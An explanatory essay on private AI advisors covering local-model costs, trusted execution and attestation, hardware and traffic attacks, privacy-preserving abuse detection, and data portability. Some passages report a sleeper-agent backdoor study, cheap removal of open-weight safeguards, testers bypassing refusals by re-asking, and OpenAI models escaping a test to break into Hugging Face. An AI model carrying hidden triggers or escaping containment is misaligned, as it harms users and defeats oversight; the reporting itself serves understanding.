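Apple's Mac Studio is one of the few desktop computers that can hold a trillion-weight model. The version with 512 GB of memory costs at least $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The memory upgrade accounts for $15,500 of that, about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025. Three of these machines, enough for Kimi K3, would cost almost $67,000.

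Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines are cheaper than one 512 GB machine, and Apple lets buyers connect them. One 256 GB machine, which costs $9,499 or more by Tsai's figures, should be able to run GLM-5.3, since Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives that model's minimum as 217 GB, presumably after heavy quantization.

AI companies are themselves a large part of the reason for these prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose 369% in a year, mostly because of demand from AI data centres, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to

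4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5

times what it was. The market research firm TrendForce expects further rises in every quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, its forecasts come to between 8% and 31% over the year. So the companies that run hosted advisors are making it more expensive to do without them, though nothing suggests that they intend this.

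Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day for four years, or 29,200 in all. The table leaves out electricity, which adds little at this rate of use, and the machine's resale value after four years.

| | Trillion-weight model at home | 30-billion-weight model at home | Hosted Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory needed at 4 bits | 500 GB | 15 GB | none |
| Machine | Mac Studio, 512 GB | cheapest Mac Studio | any phone |
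| Cost over four years | $22,299 | $2,499 | $1,402 |
| Cost per question | 76 cents | 9 cents | 5 cents |

(The last column uses Anthropic's price for software developers, with 1,000 tokens in each question and each answer.)

The hosted model is the best and cheapest of the three, though open-weight models on rented servers can cost less. In AISI's hacking tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices.

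A private machine is expensive per question mainly because it stands idle. Twenty answers of 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second take 400 seconds, less than half a percent of the day. A shared server is busy most of the time, and it can also work on many answers at once. When it has read 15 GB of weights, it can use them to write the next token for fifty people in little more time than for one. (The saving is smaller with experts, because different people's questions need different ones.)

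People can share a machine without a large company. If 50 members of a club or a small school shared the $22,299 Mac and asked 20 questions a day each, each question would cost about 1.5 cents, a third of the price of Fable 5.2. But whoever looked after the machine could read the other members' questions, so the members would again have an operator, although one they could talk to.

### What a downloaded copy protects against

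Running a model locally keeps an operator from seeing the user's questions, cutting off access, or changing the model unnoticed. The user can calculate a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with a new hash a year later to confirm that the file hasn't changed. AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open weights.

These protections cover the model but not everything used with it. If the user's chat program searches the web, the search engine still receives the search terms. The program may also send data to its maker.

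The user also keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights, including the slants in the giraffe test and the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1. A backdoor would be harder to find. This is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary question in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 questions then has a chance of

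1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

of setting it off even once. That experiment proved that backdoors are possible, and says nothing about how many published models have one.

Developers rarely publish enough about a model's training for outsiders to inspect it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A local user can at least test the model file for as long as they like, and it won't change between tests.

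Local users also depend on the developer for the next model. If all developers stopped publishing weights today, K3.1 Pro would keep working, but it would be at least 15 months behind by December 2027. The developer can also change the licence for new versions. GLM-5.3's licence allows local and commercial use, but requires a safety review if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That clause doesn't affect people who run the model at home, but it could affect those who rent it from a very large cloud company.

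### Rented hosting and the House report

The hardware is expensive, so most people who use the large open-weight models probably rent them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That equals 20 billion questions and answers of the size priced above, though software that writes code probably accounts for a lot of it.

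A company that hosts an open-weight model has the usual powers of an operator. But customers can switch to another company that hosts the same weights, and testers can compare the host's answers with those of a reference copy. ChatGPT users can't move GPT-6 Astra to another company on the same terms.

American businesses have adopted this arrangement with Chinese models in particular. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on the practice by two Republicans, its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

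Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

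The chairmen compare these models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. But Alibaba can't read what Airbnb's guests write or switch the model off, and the chairmen accept that hosting in the United States greatly reduces the risk of data going to China. The comparison works better for hidden behaviour and dependence. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, whose customers may never learn where the model came from. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Changing the model's host should be much easier.

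They also warn that supply could tighten. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. According to the chairmen, Chinese developers have used fake accounts to harvest answers from American models and copy their abilities. If they keep up largely by doing this, better defences at the American companies would lengthen the lag, including for people who run Chinese models at home.

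*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. Building American models would help local users regardless of one's view of China, since it would give them another source of new models. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all of it. In August, after the lawmakers wrote to DoorDash, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), which quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

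### Weights that nobody can recall

The features that protect a local user also protect a criminal. AISI says that once developers publish the weights, they permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve filters or withdraw the model. They can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The House chairmen put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. In its own tests of open models, AISI hardly needed to remove any safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

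The danger is clearest in hacking. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An American developer said publicly in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its own developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

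One reply is that defenders need capable models too. When OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls this claim overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. I find Papadatos more convincing about hospitals, which are slow to install even the fixes they already have, and Delangue more convincing about companies with their own security staff.

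Another reply is that the lag gives defenders time to act. If open models reach a dangerous level six months after closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have six months to find and fix the flaws first. AISI calls this preparation time. It has shrunk from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. A smaller lag helps people who want a private advisor, but it gives people who defend old computer systems less time to fix them.

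Developers can lengthen this period by holding back the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The model's hacking skills had grown faster than the company expected. Z.ai added two weeks of safety tests and published the weights on 28 August. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a release for safety reasons.

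The two-week delay added only about 7% to the six- or seven-month lag that defenders already had. A longer delay would give them more time, but the developer might lose customers to a competitor that published first. It also wouldn't make the weights any easier to recall, so the tests before release have to be much better than those for a hosted model.

Governments have mostly left the decision to developers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of powerful models reportedly don't cover open ones.

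A ban on all open weights would go much further than the danger requires, because AISI is worried about the most capable models, and a person asking about a mole can manage with a far smaller one. A limit based on tested abilities would leave small models unrestricted for now. But if consumer hardware catches up within about a year, a model that runs on one graphics card in late 2027 could have some of the abilities that led developers to hold back their best models in 2026.

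## Hosted systems built so the operator cannot read queries

People who can't afford a machine that runs a large model could still keep their questions private if a hosted advisor ran on hardware that prevented its operator from reading them. Several companies now offer something close to this. Most of these services decrypt the question inside a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's administrator can't read. Ordinary end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, doesn't work here because the model needs readable text.

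### How a phone checks a server

Even if memory is protected, the operator could run a program inside it that copies every question into a log. The user's phone therefore also needs attestation to check which program is running. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how the company does this.

When a server starts, a small security processor on its AMD chip calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the software as it loads. Each layer of software then checks the hash of the next, up to the program that runs the model. The software also compares the graphics processor with reference values from its maker, Nvidia, and shuts down if they don't match.

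A phone that wants to connect sends a random number. The protected part of the server creates a new pair of keys, a public one to give out and a private one that never leaves. The chip then signs a report:

report = Sign<sub>chip</sub>(software measurement, hash of the public key, random number)

The signing key comes from a secret that AMD built into that one chip. The report includes the public key because Meta could otherwise show the phone a genuine report but give it Meta's own key. The random number stops Meta from replaying an old report from software with a known flaw.

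The phone checks the signature against an AMD key stored in the app. It also requires proof that the measurement appears in a public log kept by Cloudflare, a separate internet company, and that Meta has not revoked it. If these checks pass, the phone and the protected software agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the question with it. Meta's other machines pass along only encrypted text. The protected software decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and keeps nothing, so the phone must resend the whole conversation with each new message.

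### Who still has to be trusted

If AMD's main signing key leaked, or a government made AMD certify a false chip, phones would accept a fake server.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. People still have to read the program and check the log for unexplained entries. According to Meta's paper, the log Cloudflare keeps lacks the mathematical structure that would let outsiders prove that no one had rewritten it. Users therefore also rely on Cloudflare's honesty.

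Users also have to trust WhatsApp itself, because Meta writes the app and the app does all the checking of Meta's servers. A version that skipped the checks could send questions anywhere. Researchers would probably notice such a version if everyone received it, but less easily if only a few people did. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds outside network companies and abuse monitoring to the things users have to trust.

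Apple fills nearly all these roles itself. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple in effect owns the attestation keys for its service, which limits what attestation can guarantee. This may not add much risk for iPhone owners, because they already trust Apple with everything on their phones.

### The services in use

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* became the model for later systems in 2024. Apple's devices send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software, and Apple promised to publish every version of that software within 90 days. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging.

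Apple originally ran the system on its own chips. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Apple rebuilt its assistant Siri around a custom version of Google's Gemini running on Nvidia processors. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said Apple never stores the data. A month later, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that some features now use Google's servers and that a pop-up tells users so. People who use those features depend on more companies than Apple's customers did in 2024.

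Google announced its system in November 2025 in *Private AI Compute*. The system's ordinary processors use AMD's protection, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The models run on Google's own AI chips, on a hardened platform that Google says is comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. Google designs the AI chips, writes the software and runs the data center.

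The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google, but did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. It found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it, which is the main concern for anyone worried about operators' power.

Meta's Incognito Chat, announced on 13 May 2026, brings this kind of protection to a general chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) notes that Meta can't use these chats for advertising if the system works as described. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would use people's ordinary AI chats to personalise ads.

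Confer is a much smaller service from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the private messenger Signal. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) reports that it runs entirely on open-source software and that users can verify it cryptographically. Unlimited use cost $35 a month in January, according to TechCrunch.

| Service | What attestation covers | What outsiders can inspect |
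|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024 design) | all code, checked against a public log | every published version, and some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | software on the protected servers | an open-source connection library and NCC Group's public report |
| Meta Private Processing | programs, model and system prompt, checked against Cloudflare's log | programs, for eligible researchers, but not the model or prompt |
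| Confer | the service's software | all of the software |
| OpenAI Private Inference (alpha test) | the environment in which the model runs | no software that OpenAI has announced |

*OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Apple's and Google's systems for needing proprietary hardware, which prevents other companies from adopting them. It proposes an open design for ordinary servers.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few business customers on 25 November 2026 and had not set a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that customers' questions stay encrypted outside attested hardware.

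Ordinary ChatGPT users have no comparable protection. In October OpenAI let them lock chats with a PIN, which keeps out other people who have access to their device. But *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) found that the lock changes neither how OpenAI stores the chats nor whether it trains on them. Many businesses can get zero data retention, under which the operator deletes questions and answers once it has processed them. This promise is useful, but the operator's servers still decrypt the text, and the customer can't check that the operator deletes it.

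### The cost in speed

Protection slows a large model only slightly. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, and the loss shrank as inputs grew longer. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a private chat system on the same processor and found the extra delay negligible with a model of 32 billion weights. The calculations inside the processor run at nearly full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out, and a question is only a few kilobytes of text. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell processors run almost as fast with protection as without.

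If an answer costs 4.8 cents to produce and protection makes the machine 7% slower, the new cost is

4.8 / 0.93 ≈ 5.2 cents

so privacy adds less than half a cent.

Keeping nothing between messages may cost more. An ordinary service can save its intermediate results from one message to the next, while Meta's protected model has to read the whole conversation again. In a chat of 20 rounds that each add 500 tokens, it reads

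500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens

instead of 10,000. (Reading is much cheaper than writing, so the bill doesn't rise tenfold.) Engineers also lose some of the tools they normally use to repair a failing server.

Operators have a commercial reason to accept such costs. A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference explains that the same hardware can protect a model's weights as well as users' data. A developer could then place a valuable model in someone else's data centre with less fear of theft.

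### Attacks on the hardware and the traffic

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. Someone with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected. They showed that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. A few weeks earlier, another team had used a device that cost about $50 to defeat the protection on servers with an older type of memory.

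Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and fears hackers, since the data centre has locks and guards. It is much less reassuring for a user who wants protection from the company that runs the data centre, because that company controls who can reach the hardware.

Meta's paper lists further gaps. The H100's own memory is not encrypted, and neither are the links between H100s working on the same answer. Meta considers both hard to exploit because the data moves so fast, and notes that Blackwell can encrypt the links.

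Operators can make physical attacks harder to carry out and less useful. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. Meta publishes a list of the chips it has authorised, so a key stolen from an AMD chip that isn't on the list won't work. Both companies route requests without knowing who sent them, so an attacker who has broken into one machine can't direct a particular person's questions to it.

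Suppose an attacker controls one server in 1,000, and each question goes to a random server. Someone who asks 20 questions a day sends 7,300 a year, of which the attacker would read about seven. The chance of escaping altogether is

0.999<sup>7,300</sup> ≈ 0.07%

so almost every regular user would lose something, but the attacker would get scattered conversations with no names on them.

Eavesdroppers can also infer the topic of a conversation from encrypted traffic without decrypting it. An advisor usually sends its answer a few words at a time, and the size and timing of the pieces depend on the words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft recorded these patterns for 28 models and trained software to recognise questions about money laundering. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, the software found 5%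 to 20% of the money laundering conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms.

An internet company or a government watching the network could carry out this attack even if the operator could read nothing, so a trusted execution environment does not prevent it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded with countermeasures; OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, added random amounts of padding to each piece of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding and the two other defences they tested made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

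### Hiding who asks

An anonymous relay hides the user's identity from the operator but doesn't by itself keep the operator from reading the question. Apple and Meta use Oblivious HTTP, in which the phone encrypts its request and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the user's IP address but can't read the request, while the operator receives the request but not the address.

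The operator still needs to keep out spammers, so it gives each genuine user anonymous tokens. Apple's tokens use blind signatures, which work like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Apple can later recognise its signature but can't tell which user it gave the token to.

A relay can also work without protected hardware. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai forwards people's questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others but withholds the users' IP addresses. This is cheap and works with the best closed models, but the operator can read every question, and the contents may identify the user, as Thelma Arnold's searches identified her. The relay company and the operator could also identify the user by combining their records.

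### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't decrypt. If E(*x*) is the encrypted form of *x*, the server can combine E(3) and E(4) to get E(7) or E(12). A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run the whole model this way and return an answer that only the user can decrypt.

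Each step adds a little random noise to the encrypted numbers, however, and the server has to keep removing it before it ruins the result. That takes an enormous amount of computation. *Cachemir* (2026), one of the faster systems, needs a little under 100 seconds on a graphics processor to write one token with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. An answer of 300 tokens would take up to

300 × 100 seconds ≈ 8.3 hours

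compared with six seconds at the 50 tokens per second that a good home machine can manage. Homomorphic encryption is practical for smaller jobs. Apple uses it to look up unknown callers without learning their numbers.

Another method splits each number between servers that belong to different organisations. To hide a 7, the phone might send 112 to one server and −105 to the other, each of which looks random on its own. If the model has to multiply the number by 3, each server multiplies its own part, and the phone adds the results, 336 and −315, to get 21. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and a language model has to do such multiplications constantly. In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight Llama model across three servers at about five minutes per token, or 25 hours for the same 300-token answer.

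Splitting protects users only while the servers' owners don't pool their shares, so one operator running all the servers could read the queries. Neither method in its basic form proves which model produced the answer. Both are still thousands of times too slow for conversation, though speeds have improved a lot and will probably keep improving.

### What private hosting does to the five powers

If the hardware and software work as intended, the operator can't read questions or build a query log. With such a system, OpenAI would have had no chats to keep when it was ordered to keep deleted ones. Some text can still leave the protected hardware through the features around the model. To get current information, Meta's private chatbot sends out up to five searches of 100 characters each for every message. Users can see the search terms and switch searching off.

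Attestation can also expose silent tuning, provided it covers the weights and the system prompt. A phone that accepted only prompts in a public log would have refused to connect to Grok while its published prompts differed from the ones in use. Meta logs its prompts and models only as hashes, so outsiders could see that a prompt changed on a certain day but not whether Meta had corrected a date or added a sponsor. NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed the system prompts for message summaries for Meta, so an operator can at least show unpublished prompts to a reviewer it hires. Publishing the prompts would be better, because users could then read the instructions their own phones had checked.

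The operator can still steer users. Weights with a trained-in bias pass attestation, because it only checks the file against a list and doesn't evaluate its contents. The protected software can also read the question and adapt its pitch to the person asking. But the operator can no longer learn from millions of conversations which pitch worked, unless it collects results in some other way, such as through sales.

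The operator can still cut people off, because it decides who gets tokens and can switch off the servers. Anonymity might make a cutoff broader. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would be even harder to apply only to foreigners if the operator knew less about its users.

A government can't get old conversations from an operator that never had them, but it can order changes for the future. Altered software would have to appear in the public log, so a secret order would risk exposure, though it could stay secret if nobody understood the new entry. The government can also order the operator to close the private service or stop offering it in one country. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption in Britain after a similar demand.

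### Catching abuse without reading questions

An operator that can't read conversations can't notice a planned shooting and call the police. It also has more trouble discovering that its advisor has been giving dangerous medical advice. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise such an advisor. Outside testers can still send it their own questions, but they will miss problems that arise only in real use.

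Filters can run inside the protected hardware and refuse a dangerous request without telling anyone. They work less well against an attacker who divides a job into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each of eight requests is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary researcher. One such request raises the odds only to 3 in 10,000. All eight together raise them to

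3<sup>8</sup> / 10,000 = 0.66

or a probability of about 40%, which is certainly worth investigating. (This assumes that the requests are independent clues.) Anonymous tokens prevent exactly this linking of requests.

The two leading American operators have tried to solve this for business customers. Anthropic had required these customers to accept 30 days' storage for its most capable models. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing an alternative. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's machines or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected abuse but don't see the conversation. The exception is images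 that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which the company keeps and has people review.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that also stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. It sends alerts straight to the customer and entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Anthropic had seen criminals use logins stolen from business customers, and a company alerted to a stolen login will want to act on it.

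This approach doesn't transfer easily to the public. Someone planning an attack from their own account would receive the alert about themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme does not change consumer ChatGPT plans. A public version would have to send its signals to the operator or an independent body, and mistakes would be hard to correct. A business can appeal by showing OpenAI the conversation, but a person would have to give up the privacy that the system was meant to protect. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

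The signals themselves can reveal to the operator what queries contain. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, each signal can take 64 values, enough to indicate that someone is planning a cyberattack, but also that someone is planning a strike. Whoever can add a category can decide what the operator learns, and a government could demand a new one. If the list of categories were public and part of the attested software, users could at least check before asking a question which subjects would trigger a signal.

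## Competition, data portability and publicly run models in practice

Even with private hosting, an operator can steer users and cut them off. Rival operators can limit both powers if they are independent of one another and enough people compare the operators' answers or can easily leave.

### Who uses which advisor

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates shares from visits to the websites of seven large advisors.

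| Advisor | Worldwide, October 2025 | Worldwide, October 2026 | United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 56.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini | 14.0% | 24.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 11.7% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek | 4.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot together | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

Web visits don't include phone app use, and the ranking also omits Meta AI and Chinese services such as Doubao. Among American phone apps, Meta AI had overtaken Gemini by September, with 17.7% of daily users against 17.2%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

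Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. For these seven advisors, the worldwide total fell from about 5,580 to about 3,970 in a year. That is still more than twice 1,800, the level above which a market counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

ChatGPT's share fell mainly because use of other advisors grew. Its visits fell by only 2% over the year, while total visits to all seven advisors rose 27%. Some users surely left ChatGPT and others replaced them, but Gemini and Claude seem to have grown mostly by attracting new use.

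### How many people compare answers

Estimates of how many people use more than one advisor vary widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two in the past six months. Apptopia found that 86% of American app users regularly used only one in the second quarter of 2026.

Both figures could be right. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums, where people like trying new tools. Apptopia counted an app only if a person opened it at least five times in a month, and would have missed someone who used ChatGPT's app and Gemini's website.

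A survey of American adults in February 2026 falls somewhere between the two. The percentages who ever use each of seven chatbots, in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), add up to 116. Since about half of adults use chatbots at all, the average user has tried

116 / 50 ≈ 2.3

of them. But someone who tried Gemini once last spring won't notice that ChatGPT has begun recommending a different clinic. For checking one operator against another, Apptopia's stricter count is the more relevant one. A small minority can still protect everyone else if they publicise what they find, as Grok's users did.

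People who try a rival app don't usually spend less time in their old one either. Apptopia followed four groups of people who downloaded a second app, such as Grok users who added ChatGPT. In three of the groups, people then spent more time in their old app than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5% over the next 30 days.

### What keeps people where they are

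Saved memory is one reason for users to stay with an AI advisor. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. A user who has spent a year discussing their job, their family and a changing mole with one advisor would find it a nuisance to start again with another.

Google also has an advantage that exporting data cannot remove. With the user's permission, Gemini can use Gmail, Photos and Search history (Google's *Make the switch* (2026)), all of which Google already holds. OpenAI can also offer a connection to Gmail, but Google sets the terms.

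Default placement on phones also helps Google. It planned to replace Google Assistant on Android with Gemini during 2026, which would raise Gemini's use without anyone changing their behaviour, as PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* points out. The ban on exclusive deals in the American search case also covers Gemini, though Google may still pay for non-exclusive placement.

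Defaults seem to be better at bringing people in than at keeping them. American visits to Microsoft's Copilot site roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, apparently because another Microsoft product was sending people there. About two-thirds of those visits ended after a single page, and by October visits had fallen back to about their February level.

Habit may matter as well. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first advisor was ChatGPT rated ChatGPT 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor, though the second group may have been harder to please.

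### Moving from ChatGPT to Gemini

If the person with the changing mole decides to switch to Gemini, they have to export their data and upload it themselves, because the two services have no direct link for transferring it.

To move chats from ChatGPT to Gemini, a user first requests an export in ChatGPT's settings. The export, which OpenAI says can take up to seven days to arrive, is a ZIP file containing the conversations in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The user then uploads the file to Gemini, which accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 GB, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The old chats appear in Gemini's menu, and the user can search and continue them.

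Users transfer memory in a separate step. Gemini gives them a prompt that asks ChatGPT to write down the information it has about them, and they paste the reply into Gemini. They therefore rely on the old operator's model for the summary. There's no sign that ChatGPT withholds anything, but a summary can easily miss something, and the user may find out only when Gemini gives advice that doesn't account for it.

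The text of the conversations about the mole should transfer intact. Particle News reports that the import leaves out images, files and attachments, so any photographs of the mole will be missing. If the new advisor can connect to medical records, the user has to set up that connection again.

Exporting chats copies them, and OpenAI keeps the originals unless the user deletes them. Google saves the imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training models. Someone who switches for privacy could therefore end up with two operators holding the same conversations.

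Claude would suit this user less well because its memory focuses on work and may drop imported personal details, such as a mole. The company also still describes the import feature as experimental. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* does supply a more careful prompt, which asks the old advisor to keep the user's own words and confirm that the list is complete.

People who have lost their accounts can't run any of these prompts. OpenAI lets users who can't sign in request their data through a separate website (OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*). These users could then ask another model to write the summary from the exported chats.

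Even imperfect tools reduce an operator's control over users. In the telehealth example, halving the loss from switching, from 0.1 to 0.05, would also halve the share of unsuited users to whom the operator could recommend the subscription, from one in seven to one in 14.

### Keeping the memory somewhere else

Users wouldn't need to move their memories if they kept them outside the advisor. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, makes this technically possible. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and Anthropic later transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

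Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program that holds data, such as a calendar or a collection of notes, runs a small server that lists the actions it offers, such as "search notes". The advisor's software gives this list to the model. When the model chooses an action, the software sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. A common standard reduces the number of connectors needed to link seven advisors to 100 programs from 700, one for each pair, to 107, one for each advisor and each program.

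A user could keep years of notes in one such program and let any advisor consult them, so switching advisors would take little more than reconnecting the program. But the operator still decides which servers its advisor may connect to and which plans allow those connections, and whatever the model reads from the notes passes through the operator's machines.

MCP also doesn't specify a format for memories. A small project, Portable AI Memory, has proposed a common format, but according to the project's document *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, OpenAI doesn't support the format and export files can change without notice.

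### The legal right to take data away

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, personal data they have "provided" to a company, and to pass it to another company. This right applies when the company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or a contract. The person can also ask for a direct transfer where this is technically feasible, but the receiving company doesn't have to accept the data.

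The EU right to data portability covers only personal data that the user has "provided". EU data protection authorities decided in 2017 that this includes data a company records by observing someone, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from it. The right therefore covers the questions a user asks an AI advisor. It probably doesn't cover a memory the software inferred from them, such as "worries about skin cancer", although the user can ask to see it under the separate right of access.

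The legal right did not get Europeans better tools. Google left out the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland when it launched its imports in March 2026. British users began to get the imports on 29 April, according to PPC Land (2026), and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported a wider European release.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would require much more of the largest companies, including free, continuous and real-time access to users' data, but it applies only to services the European Commission has designated. The services it can designate include "virtual assistants", defined as software that answers requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. An advisor that books flights seems to fit this definition better than one that only talks.

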